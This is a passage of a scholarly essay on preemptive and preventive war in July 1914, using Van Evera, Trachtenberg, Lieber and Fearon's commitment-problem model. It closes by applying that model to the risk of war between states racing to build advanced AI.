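During those two weeks, the army that had started mobilizing first would be ahead. General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that once Germany began, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up its reservists. His Austrian counterpart, Conrad von Hötzendorf, feared that the Russians would attack his troops in Galicia, on the Russian border, before the troops had finished deploying. On 30 July Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize because every hour of delay made the situation worse. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought that if Germany fell behind, East Prussia, West Prussia and perhaps Posen and Silesia would be at Russia's mercy.

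The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first, though at other moments in the crisis he too wanted to move early.

Many of these warnings came from soldiers who were pressing their governments for an order and had reason to make waiting sound disastrous. But they convinced at least some of the civilians whose support they needed. Russia's agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, told the foreign minister that delay would lead to "certain catastrophe".

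### From the first secret orders to Liège

Full mobilization was the last of several stages. A government could first take preliminary measures, such as recalling men from leave and guarding the railways. A country with several frontiers could also try to mobilize on only one of them.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia sends out secret orders for preliminary mobilization. France begins preliminary measures of its own. |
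| 27 July | German intelligence concludes that Russia's preparations have begun. Russia warns Austria-Hungary that it will mobilize if Austrian troops enter Serbia. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia orders a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary alone. Germany warns Russia that it will mobilize in reply. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization at 6 p.m. |
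| 31 July | Germany orders preliminary mobilization and sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | Germany and France order full mobilization. Germany declares war on Russia and sends troops into Luxembourg. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany. |
| 5 August | German troops attack the forts around the Belgian city of Liège. |

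The Russian government announced a partial mobilization to back up its warnings over Serbia and to offset Austrian preparations. Its generals then reported that they had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. If they improvised one, they said, they would disrupt the railway timetables and could not mobilize properly against Germany afterwards. The government then had to choose between backing down and general mobilization, and on 30 July it ordered general mobilization.

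The German army could not mobilize and then wait at the frontier, as other armies could, because its plan combined mobilization with an attack. To avoid a long war on two fronts, Germany meant to defeat France first by marching through Belgium, and for that it needed to capture the railway junction at Liège with its bridges and tunnels intact. Belgium would strengthen the city's defences as soon as it mobilized, and might destroy the bridges and tunnels if it expected an attack. German units therefore had to set off as soon as mobilization was ordered. The General Staff kept the plan so secret that Bethmann Hollweg, Admiral Tirpitz and possibly the Kaiser himself did not know of it. Any country whose preparations led Germany to mobilize would therefore start a war, and some of the German leaders who had to decide on mobilization did not know how little time they would have after ordering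 it.

### Five acts and the case for preemption

Van Evera reduced the question of whether the war was preemptive to the motives behind five acts:

- Russia's preliminary mobilization of 25–26 July;
- Russia's partial mobilization of 29 July;
- Russia's general mobilization of 30 July;
- France's preliminary measures of 25–30 July;
- Germany's attack on Liège.

Although the French and Russian measures were not acts of war, they helped bring on the German mobilization, which led straight to an attack. The participants' testimony was too patchy for Van Evera to establish their motives directly, so he looked at whether leaders valued a short lead, believed that anyone could gain one in secret, and tried to gain one.

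Russian leaders had some reason to worry that other powers could mobilize in secret. During the Balkan crisis of 1912, the army learned that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, also believed that Germany could carry out much of its mobilization quietly by sending personal notices to its reservists. He seems to have thought that Russia could mobilize quietly too, not realizing that the army would put up posters. On the morning of the general mobilization, the German ambassador arrived at the foreign ministry carrying one of these red posters, stunning the officials there.

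Joffre had similar fears about Germany. He had seen a German planning document that described "quiet measures" to prepare for mobilization. A dispatch from the French ambassador in Berlin, dated 21 July but delivered only on the 28th, convinced him that the Germans had been taking such measures for at least a week. Van Evera, in his 2018 lecture notes *Origins of World War I, Part II*, says the intelligence that Germany could mobilize in secret was false. In terms of Schelling's model, Joffre was reacting to a false alarm. Van Evera also raises the possibility that German intelligence had spread the story on purpose, to make France and Russia nervous enough to move first and take the blame. This is only a conjecture, but the simple model leaves out the possibility that a side that wants war can exploit its opponent's fear of surprise.

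The German planners themselves apparently did not believe that either side could mobilize secretly. They hoped for surprise only against Belgium.

Van Evera also worked out how much time a secret start could gain. During the crisis, governments detected signs of most major secret mobilizations in roughly 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within one to two days. Russia's preliminary orders went out between 4 p.m. on 25 July and about 3.30 the next morning. The first reports reached Berlin early on the 26th, and at 4 p.m. on the 27th the German intelligence board concluded that the preparations were real. Germany reacted faster to Russia's general mobilization. It had reliable confirmation by 11.45 a.m. on 31 July and ordered its own preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m., nineteen hours after the Russian order. French preparations were harder to spot, and the Germans seem to have discovered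 them about two days late.

A government that moved first would therefore be one to two days ahead of its rival instead of one to two days behind, a gain of at most about two to four days. By Joffre's reckoning, this was worth between 20 and 48 miles of French territory. Before and during the crisis, leaders had spoken as if a lead of one to three days would matter, so the advantage they worried about was roughly the size of the one available.

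Russia, France and Germany tried to conceal four of the five acts. Russia announced the other, its partial mobilization, to Germany and Austria-Hungary. Van Evera thinks the secrecy suggests that governments believed a head start was possible and worth having.

A government may mobilize secretly to avoid provoking its neighbour as well as to gain surprise, so secrecy is weaker evidence of a preemptive motive than it looks. According to a Russian foreign ministry record, Sazonov wanted to mobilize without a public announcement to avoid worsening relations with Germany. Governments also gave up the advantage of surprise on several occasions. Germany told France about its preliminary measures on 29 July and again on the 31st, and France put off full mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums. Van Evera acknowledged that states sometimes conceded the initiative, and concluded that the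 war was preemptive only "in some modest measure".

Of the five acts, the attack on Liège has the least to do with reciprocal fear. It was preemptive in that Germany attacked before Belgium could prepare its defences, but Germany did not fear a Belgian attack. It hurried because of its own plan to invade France. The German army took Liège later than it had hoped, but still in time to march on into France. The plan for Liège helps explain why German mobilization led at once to war, but it is not evidence that Germany feared being struck first.

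### The cult of the offensive

A head start of two to four days is valuable only if an army can use it to take something important. Van Evera argued that Europeans overestimated how much an army could take in that time because they believed attackers had a large advantage. He called this belief the cult of the offensive, a phrase close to one in Joffre's memoirs.

Two recent wars, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, had shown the strength of entrenched defenders. Machine guns, barbed wire and repeating rifles had made it very dangerous to advance across open ground, and railways helped a defender bring up reserves. European officers mostly explained these lessons away. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to have a mathematical proof that better firearms helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers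 fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If all the rifles fire ten times as fast, the difference grows to 10,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The attackers still have only twice as many rifles as the defenders, and the defenders now fire 10,000 bullets a minute instead of 1,000, from behind cover, at men in the open. Other officers argued that attacking would raise the troops' morale enough to overcome the defenders' fire. Even in Belgium, some officers wanted an offensive strategy, arguing that the great powers might otherwise ignore them.

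Many German leaders also expected other countries to give way to a strong attacker instead of joining forces against it. Moltke hoped to reach an understanding with Belgium once its government saw how serious the situation was, and the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, thought the German fleet might keep Britain neutral. Instead, Belgium resisted the invasion and Britain entered the war.

The political scientist Jack Snyder looked for the source of these beliefs in the armies themselves. According to Knowledge Should Be Free's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), a reader's notes on an article Snyder published in 1984, he argued that military technology should have made Europe very stable, but the armies' offensive doctrines left every state afraid of invasion. According to YouScribe's description of his book *The Ideology of the Offensive*,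 Snyder argued that military planners' calculations often give way to their organization's interest in autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth. These interests could favour attack, because a general staff that plans an offensive chooses the time and place, can prepare everything in advance with little interference from politicians, and has a good argument for a bigger army. Planners also oversimplify their task, which introduces further bias. If Snyder is right, two countries can frighten each other into war even when their weapons favour defence.

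Belief in the offensive made governments much more afraid of moving second. They thought a small lead could bring a quick victory, so they could not tolerate letting the enemy have it. Had they expected trenches to stop a somewhat larger army, they could have waited two days to find out whether a report of mobilization was true. Van Evera thought faith in the offensive had this effect only when combined with the reserve system, which could change the balance of forces within days, and the belief that a country could mobilize secretly for a short time.

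The same beliefs affected the war plans. Van Evera thinks Germany should have kept the later plan of the elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff in 1914. That plan was to defend against France and make a limited attack on Russia. With a plan like it, Germany could have mobilized without invading Belgium, and the war might have stayed in eastern Europe. But German planners expected France to attack as soon as they were busy in the east, and doubted they could hold out against the combined numbers of France and Russia.

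### Allies who needed an attack

Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that the offensive plans had a better reason behind them, which was that states with exposed allies needed to be able to attack (summarized in Knowledge Should Be Free's *1914 Revisited*, 2021). An army that can only defend its own frontier cannot do much for an ally on the far side of the enemy. If France and Russia had both stayed behind their fortifications, Germany could have held off one with a small force and sent most of its army against the other, so each needed the other to attack early. Russia could also hardly help Serbia without threatening Austria-Hungary.

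Some of Van Evera's own evidence supports this. During the crisis, a French commentator calculated that for every Serbian soldier killed, Germany could send one more Prussian soldier against France, because Austria-Hungary could take on more of the fighting with Russia. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, felt he could not ask Russia not to mobilize, because he expected it to reply that Germany was much readier for war and that delay would be a tremendous risk. Russia had no purely defensive preparations that he could recommend instead.

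Van Evera would answer that the cult of the offensive itself created this dependence on allies. In his lecture notes, France supports Russia's mobilization because it doubts that it could survive a German attack alone. If France had understood how strong the defence was, it could have worried less about Russia's fate, and Russia less about Serbia's. Serbia's record partly supports him. It threw back the Austrian invasions of 1914 largely by itself, as one would expect if defence was strong. But it collapsed in 1915 after Germany and Bulgaria joined the attack, so a small ally may need outside help even when defenders have the advantage.

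Ambition may also have shaped the plans. FPRI's *The Outbreak of the First World War*, a description of a book on the German and Austro-Hungarian decisions, attributes both countries' offensives to political goals as well as military doctrine. If alliances and ambitions required attacks, even governments that fully understood trench warfare might have planned offensives and worried about losing a few days. Better military judgement would have reduced the danger but might not have removed it.

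### Whether leaders lost control

A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable", and Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* gave many readers the impression that railway schedules had forced statesmen into it. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but says it had considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

People usually cite a conversation on 1 August, in which the Kaiser asked whether the whole army could go east, against Russia alone, and Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The technical problem was real, but German soldiers exaggerated it, and Russian officers may have exaggerated the problems of partial mobilization. Van Evera suspects that the Russian General Staff never prepared for a partial mobilization because it thought the option dangerous and did not want civilians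 to choose it. If so, fear of Germany partly caused the rigid timetable. He also thinks the role of Russia's inflexible plans is exaggerated, since Germany apparently decided to attack after learning of the partial mobilization but before learning of the general one.

In a 1990 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg rejected the idea that political leaders lost control of events, arguing that they had understood that general mobilization would mean war. He returned to the question in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He doubts that military pressures overwhelmed a diplomatic process that would otherwise have produced an agreement, because there was so little diplomacy under way. Grey made some late efforts, but the continental governments most directly concerned hardly discussed the terms of a settlement. Trachtenberg also argues that diplomacy and military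 preparation cannot be separated, because the danger of war pushes governments to compromise. Germany's long delay before showing any interest in a political solution might therefore have been hard bargaining rather than a commitment to war.

Van Evera and Trachtenberg disagree about what Sazonov understood. Van Evera believes Sazonov mobilized because he wrongly thought there would still be time to negotiate. Jagow had told the Russians on 29 July that Germany would have to mobilize if they did. But the Russians did not know of Germany's plan to seize Liège, and a mobilized army does not usually have to attack at once. Sazonov may have expected war to follow and still underestimated how quickly it would come.

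Trachtenberg's objection works well against the view that statesmen were helpless, but less well against the claim that fear hurried them. A government can take each step deliberately and still have fewer options after each one. By 30 July, Russian ministers who trusted their generals thought they had only two choices left. They did not spend another day on diplomacy, partly because they thought Germany might use the day to prepare.

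In a reply to Trachtenberg in Jervis and colleagues, Dale Copeland maintains that France and Russia mobilized because they believed, correctly, that Germany was determined to go to war and that war was only days away. He therefore thinks scholars have spent too much effort on the exact order of the mobilizations. Stephen Schuker, who also replies to Trachtenberg there, largely agrees. He finds some enthusiasm for an early war in all three countries, but in France and Russia mainly among soldiers, who had little political power there.

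In Copeland's account, the French and Russian mobilizations were preemptive in the strict sense, since both governments expected an attack and wanted to be ready before it came. But if they were right that Germany was going to attack, their fear explains the timing of their mobilizations but not the war itself.

### Whether Germany preferred peace

The preemption story assumes that Germany, like its rivals, would rather have kept the peace. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war, and his followers differ over how much war it wanted. Van Evera sorts their views by how Germany ranked four outcomes:

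- a compromise, in which Serbia suppresses its extremist groups but survives;
- a local war, in which Austria-Hungary destroys Serbia and nobody intervenes;
- a continental war against France and Russia;
- a world war, in which Britain fights too.

| Germany's ranking, from best to worst | Preferred compromise to continental war? | Preferred compromise to world war? |
|---|---|---|
| Local war, compromise, continental war, world war | Yes | Yes |
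| Local war, continental war, compromise, world war | No | Yes |
| Continental war, local war, compromise, world war | No | Yes |
| Continental war, local war, world war, compromise | No | No |
| Continental war, world war, local war, compromise | No | No |

The usual account of mutual fear fits only the top row. In the next two rows, Germany would have fought France and Russia even if it had been certain that they would not attack, but a clear warning from Britain might have stopped it. In the bottom two rows, even a British warning would not have been enough. Van Evera attributes the second ranking to moderate members of the Fischer school, such as Imanuel Geiss, and the last to Copeland and some others.

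In 1984 Van Evera judged that Germany narrowly preferred the status quo to a world war but probably preferred a continental war to the status quo, provided that Austria-Hungary joined in and the German public had a cause it could support. The motive was partly preventive, because German leaders feared Russia's growing strength. By his own account, Germany's relationship with its two continental rivals was therefore not a stag hunt.

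Germany's behaviour during the crisis supports this. Bethmann Hollweg learned of Russia's preparations on 26 July but kept pushing Austria-Hungary forward until the 30th. A government that feared being caught unprepared would have had reason either to calm the crisis or to mobilize quickly, and Bethmann Hollweg did neither. Van Evera suggests that German leaders gave up the first move on purpose, so that Russia would look like the aggressor. When the war began, Admiral von Müller, the chief of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, wrote with satisfaction that the government had succeeded very well in making Germany appear the victim of an attack. The Kaiser's behaviour fits less well. On 28 July, after reading Serbia's reply to the ultimatum, he said that every reason for war had gone, and when he signed the mobilization order he told those around him that they would regret it.

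In *The New History of World War I*, Keir Lieber (2007) used newly available documents to make a broader case against the preemption explanation. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He also argues that they had no bold plan for a quick victory and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. A longer summary, *Lieber (2007) on new Primary Source materials*, adds that the record does not support the idea of a cult of the offensive or a short-war illusion.

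Lieber was also challenging defensive realism, the theory that states mostly seek security and often frighten each other by accident. Defensive realists had used 1914 as a central case. *The New History of World War I* (Knowledge Should Be Free, 2021) recounts that they looked for parallels between prewar Europe and the US-Soviet arms build-up from the late 1960s to the 1980s. If Germany simply wanted to dominate Europe, part of their theory rested on the wrong example.

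Snyder's reply and Lieber's response appeared together as *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). One possible defence of the older view is that ambition and the belief in the offensive went together. Jervis had argued that, because attackers seemed to have the advantage, war looked like Germany's best way both to expand and to avoid losing influence. A German leader who expected years of deadlock would have found the same ambition much less attractive.

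The evidence on whether German leaders expected a long war is mixed. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, but he would probably have said that whatever he believed. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin gave stronger evidence when he reported privately that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Germany also stored food for its army but not for its civilians. The historian Hew Strachan takes this as a sign that Germany had not been planning a war, while Van Evera thinks it shows that most German policymakers expected to beat France in about forty days. Neither explanation suggests that the government as a whole was preparing for years of fighting, although Moltke and others may have privately feared a long war.

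Lieber's argument concerns Germany, while most of Van Evera's evidence for preemption concerns France and Russia, so both can be right. Some historians don't see Germany as the aggressor. *Russian War Guilt*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes Sean McMeekin's claim that Russia deliberately sought a war with Germany while it had Britain and France as allies, and that Germany's civilian leaders wanted to keep the conflict local. If McMeekin is right, Russia's early mobilization was part of a plan and owed little to fear. Van Evera sees no sign of such a plan and credits Sazonov with four attempts to avert the war, though he admits that the Russian archives were closed for many years.

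### Which links hold

The best-supported part of the preemption explanation is that French and Russian leaders hurried their own preparations because they feared a secret German head start. Their statements, their memories of 1912 and the dates of their orders all support this. Their belief that a few days could decide a war is also well documented, even if generals overstated it for effect. They were mistaken about how long a mobilization could stay hidden, but a government that expects its enemy to gain two days in secret will act on that expectation.

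It is much less certain that this hurry caused the war. If Van Evera is right that Russia's partial mobilization was enough to make Germany decide to attack, the general mobilization may have made little difference. The early moves that mattered would then be the preliminary measures of 25–26 July and the partial mobilization. Russia made the partial mobilization openly, largely to warn Austria-Hungary.

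There is little evidence that Germany struck because it feared a French or Russian first strike. Germany's leaders let others move first, and the only target they were in a hurry to surprise was in Belgium. The claim that everyone preferred peace also fails on both Van Evera's and Lieber's readings of German preferences. July 1914 looks more like Baliga and Sjöström's game, in which a few real aggressors frighten everyone else, than like the householder and the burglar. Reassurance between France, Russia and Germany probably would not have prevented the war, though an early and credible British threat to fight might have.

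## Windows of opportunity: Germany in 1914 and rivals in an AI race

In July 1914, many German leaders worried about how strong the Russian army would be by 1917, though few thought that Russia was about to attack them. Worry about a rival's growing strength is the motive for preventive war. The time the declining side has left to act is its window of opportunity, and the same period is a window of vulnerability for the growing rival.

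*Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1999) argues that windows lead to war in two ways besides preventive attack. A declining state may rush its diplomacy to settle disputes before its power wanes, and make mistakes. Or it may give up on diplomacy because it expects the rising state to break any agreement once it is strong enough. Van Evera's earlier article on 1914 links windows to the offence-defence balance. When attack is easy, a small change in the ratio of forces greatly changes what a state can conquer, so Van Evera expects windows to be wider. The cult of the offensive would therefore have made Russia's growth look more dangerous to Germany than it was.

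Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, treats fear of decline as a motive that can contribute to many wars, not as the mark of a separate type of war. He expects its strength to depend on how fast a state thinks it will decline, how far behind it will fall, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win now with acceptable losses. Leaders' attitudes to risk, the army's political influence and trouble at home also affect it.

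### Why the rising side cannot buy its rival off

As Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), expecting to decline does not fully explain a war. War is costly, so there should be some division of whatever the two sides are quarrelling over that both would prefer to fighting. A theory has to show why they can't agree on one. Fearon attributed preventive war to a commitment problem, in which the rising side cannot bind itself to keep the agreement later.

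Suppose two states share a territory that yields 1 unit of value in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the yield of both periods, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.1 units from the war.

| | Steep decline | Mild decline |
|---|---|---|
| Declining side's chance of winning now | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Declining side's chance of winning later | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value of war now to the declining side | 1.7 | 1.3 |
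| Most that peace can be worth to it | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In the steep case, war now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the declining side. To keep the peace, the rising side can hand over the whole first-period yield of 1. In the second period, the rising side could fight with a 0.8 chance of winning and expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it will not accept less. That leaves at most 0.3 for the declining side, which attacks because peace is worth no more than 1.3 to it, less than the 1.7 from war.

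Both sides could do better than war. If the declining side received 1 now and 0.8 later, it would have 1.8 instead of 1.7, and the rising side would have 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it can expect if attacked. But in the second period, the rising side could get 0.7 by fighting and only 0.2 by keeping its word. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it will be worthless later.

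In the mild case, war is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The rising side needs to give up at least 0.8 of the first period's yield, which it can do.

In this example, no peaceful deal will hold if the fall in the declining side's chance of winning is greater than the rising side's present chance of winning plus the two sides' costs of war. In the steep case, the fall of 0.7 exceeds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In the mild case, the fall of 0.3 is less than 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The rising side's present chance matters because a state that is still very weak has little to concede now. Levy adds that this weakness makes war more likely only up to a point, because a state with an enormous lead over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat and has less reason to hurry.

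The speed of the decline also matters. If the same decline took twenty periods instead of one, the rising side could make a small concession in each. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie both preventive wars and preemptive ones, where the shift comes with the enemy's first blow. He also finds these shifts in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967.

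### How one side's window becomes mutual fear

In the steep case, the rising side can work out that its rival will attack. Waiting for the attack is worth 0.1 to it. If striking first would raise its chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.3, it could expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. It would therefore strike first, although it would much rather be left alone to grow. The declining side can foresee this, which gives it a second reason to attack.

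The householder and the burglar could both have put down their guns if each had known what the other wanted. In these cases, the rising side is right to fear its rival, and learning more about that rival would only confirm the fear.

Levy considers the combination of preventive and preemptive motives particularly destabilizing. A state that fears decline over several years can look for allies or rebuild its industry, while one that fears an attack this week has no such alternatives. He also rejects Van Evera's view that only one side can have a preventive motive, because two states may judge the trend differently. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, France feared Prussia's rise while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Even if the rising side strikes first, the declining side may have wanted the war and preferred that its rival begin it, so Levy thinks historians have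 to look at what the declining side's leaders intended, not just at the sequence of events.

### Russian rearmament and the year 1917

Russia's "Great Programme", which became law in the summer of 1914, was to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops west more quickly. Both threatened Germany's war plan, which assumed that Germany could defeat France before Russia was ready.

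Moltke had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. In the spring of 1914 he told Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, after which he did not know how Germany could cope. Jagow did not agree to provoke a war, but by 18 July he was writing to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by sheer numbers. Levy stresses that soldiers, politicians and much of the public in Germany and Austria believed war was bound to come. If a state is certain of war with a rival that is growing stronger, waiting only worsens its odds.

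Austria-Hungary's fears were more immediate. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and Russia supported it. Conrad, the Austrian chief of staff, had wanted to attack Serbia for years. In 1914 he said that war in 1908–09 would have been a game with all the cards showing and in 1912–13 a game with fair chances, but that Austria-Hungary now had to stake everything on one throw. On Levy's account, poor odds should have weakened the motive for war, but Conrad wanted it because he expected the odds to get worse.

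It is harder to show that these fears guided German policy before July. Fritz Fischer claimed that after the December 1912 meeting, Bethmann Hollweg adopted an energetic pro-war policy and saw a need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. Trachtenberg checked the memorandum Fischer cited for the second claim and found nothing in it about preparing the public for war. Bethmann Hollweg wrote that the army's and navy's new proposals seemed entirely unfeasible at first glance, and insisted that the public learn nothing about any preparations and that nobody stir up the press in their favour. This undermines the idea that the chancellor had been working towards war for eighteen months, though it doesn't rule out that the German government wanted war in 1914.

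### Whose war was preventive?

In Jervis and colleagues' 2017 forum, Trachtenberg accepts that Germany had preventive motives in 1914. He argues that this does not make Germany chiefly responsible for the war, because Russian and French leaders were thinking in much the same way.

Copeland replies that the similarity is superficial. He thinks Germany saw what might be its last good chance to fight before Russia became too strong, a danger still years away. France and Russia would have preferred to keep the status quo or negotiate, and mobilized only because they thought war was days away.

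Copeland's distinction holds for Russia, since a country whose army is about to grow by 40% has no general reason to prefer war now. It is less clear for France, whose government had extended military service to three years in 1913 against strong opposition and could not be sure of keeping the law. France may therefore have had reason to hurry even though the alliance as a whole was growing stronger.

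Schuker goes further and doubts that Germany's war was preventive at all. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, and he does not think a vague threat at some indefinite date is enough to make a war preventive. Jervis, who introduces the forum, disagrees. He writes that fear of a rearmed Russia does not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations, although better policies might have dealt with it.

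The two-period example shows why the declining side's estimate of the risk matters to this disagreement. A rising state does not have to be hostile today, since its intentions may change as its power grows. Suppose the rising side would leave its rival with 0.9 of the second period's yield if it proved harmless, but would push it down to 0.3 if it did not. Even if the declining side receives all of the first period's yield, it will prefer war if it thinks the chance of being pushed down is above one in three. Schuker thinks the German evidence for such a risk was thin, but many German leaders treated it as close to certain.

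### Why Russia did not buy time

If Germany wanted to fight before 1917, Russia should have wanted to avoid war until then. The commitment problem implies that a rising state should concede almost anything today to gain time. Russia could have let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, finished its railways and raised the matter again three years later, but it ordered a partial mobilization instead. Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan raised this puzzle in a 2017 article. Most work on preventive war examines the declining state and treats the rising one as passive.

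Russian ministers knew their forces were not ready. At their meeting on 24 July, Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, acknowledged that rearmament was incomplete but argued that earlier concessions, such as giving way over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1909, had failed to secure peace. He thought a firm stand was the better way to deter Germany.

By giving way, Russia could also have lost part of the strength it was waiting to gain. If it abandoned Serbia, it might lose its influence in the Balkans, and France might doubt the alliance's value. This is the kind of dispute Powell describes, over something that affects future bargaining power. In the two-period example, the rising side can hand over the first period's yield without becoming weaker in the second. Conceding to gain time is much less attractive if the concession itself makes the rising side weaker later.

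Copeland's argument suggests another reason, which is that conceding gains nothing if the opponent will attack anyway. This explains Russia's decisions at the end of July better than those at the beginning, when its ministers still hoped firmness would work. If they had taken Germany's fear of 1917 more seriously, they might have expected firmness to make Germany go to war sooner.

### Do states jump through windows?

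In a 1984 article, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow was sceptical that states jump through "windows of opportunity". Americans had been worrying that a temporary Soviet lead in missiles might tempt Moscow to attack, and Lebow examined past cases to see how often such temptations had led to war.

Germany had a much better opportunity to attack in 1905 than in 1914. Russia had just been beaten by Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so its ally France could expect little help. Germany pressured France over Morocco but did not attack. The United States likewise did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 to destroy the Soviet Union.

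According to Levy, Lebow's comparison is more about states that enjoy a favourable balance than states that fear losing one. If so, it shows that strength alone seldom leads a state to war, but leaves open whether fear of decline does. The German cases fit this reading, since Russia was weak in 1905 and German leaders did not yet fear its recovery.

Van Evera offers more support for the theory by attributing nine major wars since 1756, at least arguably, to real windows or to false beliefs about them. But his count starts from wars, so it leaves out windows that no state acted on. He also argues that large windows are rare and that states often exaggerate them, so the theory explains more history when it is about what leaders believed.

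He chose three cases for closer tests: Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. Japan fits best. Its fleet was about 70% as large as the American one in 1941, and its navy expected this to fall to about 30% by 1944 as new American ships entered service. Meanwhile, the American oil embargo was forcing Japan to use up its fuel reserves. Hitler also worried about time, and told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, before its lead in rearmament disappeared. But he wanted conquest in any case, so the window helps explain little more than the timing of his war.

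The American case is the most useful of the three because the war did not happen. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. NSC-68, a planning paper of April 1950, estimated that the Soviets would have 200 bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious damage. Until then the American lead was large. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the idea, and NSC-68 had already rejected preventive war. In 1953 Eisenhower still wondered privately whether the United States might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment, but his administration ruled out preventive war in 1954.

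The drawbacks of war are a large part of the explanation. Planners doubted that an atomic attack would stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. In the two-period example, if war takes 0.4 from each side's payoff instead of 0.1, war now is worth 1.4 to the declining side even in the steep case. Peace can be worth up to 1.6, so the decline no longer leads to war.

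The window still affected American policy. Trachtenberg argued that American leaders avoided escalation in late 1950, when they felt unprepared, and became more willing to risk it once their forces had grown. Counting only preventive wars would miss this effect.

### A lead in advanced AI

Some writers expect advanced AI to cause a steeper decline than any of these. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at most intellectual work, might use it to speed up its AI research. That could lead to superintelligence and a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every other state. A rival that expects this would have to act before the leader gains that advantage.

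*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this situation and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The essay calls such a war "pre-emptive", though by the usual definition it would be preventive. *Against racing to AGI* likewise considers preventive war especially plausible if the leader will not, or cannot, credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. As in the example, the leader's promise would be hard to believe because nobody could punish it for breaking its word once it had a decisive advantage.

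The usual case for racing treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with a game in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper rejects this ranking of outcomes because a race also raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. If those risks make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which countries race mainly because they expect others to. But even the prisoner's dilemma makes racing look too attractive if it omits the third option of attacking a rival that is pulling ahead.

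*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that a country would go to war over a rival's lead in AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. The leading contenders, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Spies might also copy the leader's advances, so its advantage would not last. James Fearon, whose bargaining theory these arguments use, doubts that AI would make nuclear deterrents useless, because states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

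In this argument, nuclear weapons deter war as the Soviet army did in 1950, by making it so destructive that even a steep decline may be preferable. But this protection depends on both deterrents surviving. A country that believes its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or stop its missiles would expect to lose its deterrent as well as the race if it waited. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the paper argues that a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The argument that policymakers will not take this prospect seriously is also likely to weaken with time. The paper suggests that the early stages of such self-improvement are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents.

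Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because governments can count aircraft and missiles, but measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. One government might believe it had five years while another believed it had six months. Van Evera finds that states have often exaggerated windows they could measure fairly well, so there is little reason to expect better judgement about AI. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

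AI could also ease the commitment problem. The paper on the triple risk mentions that AGI might help states make binding commitments and monitor arms control agreements. If the leader in an AI race could prove that its systems would not act against a rival, the rival would have less reason to attack. But such tools would help most before the technology that provides them exists.

### Deterrence by sabotage

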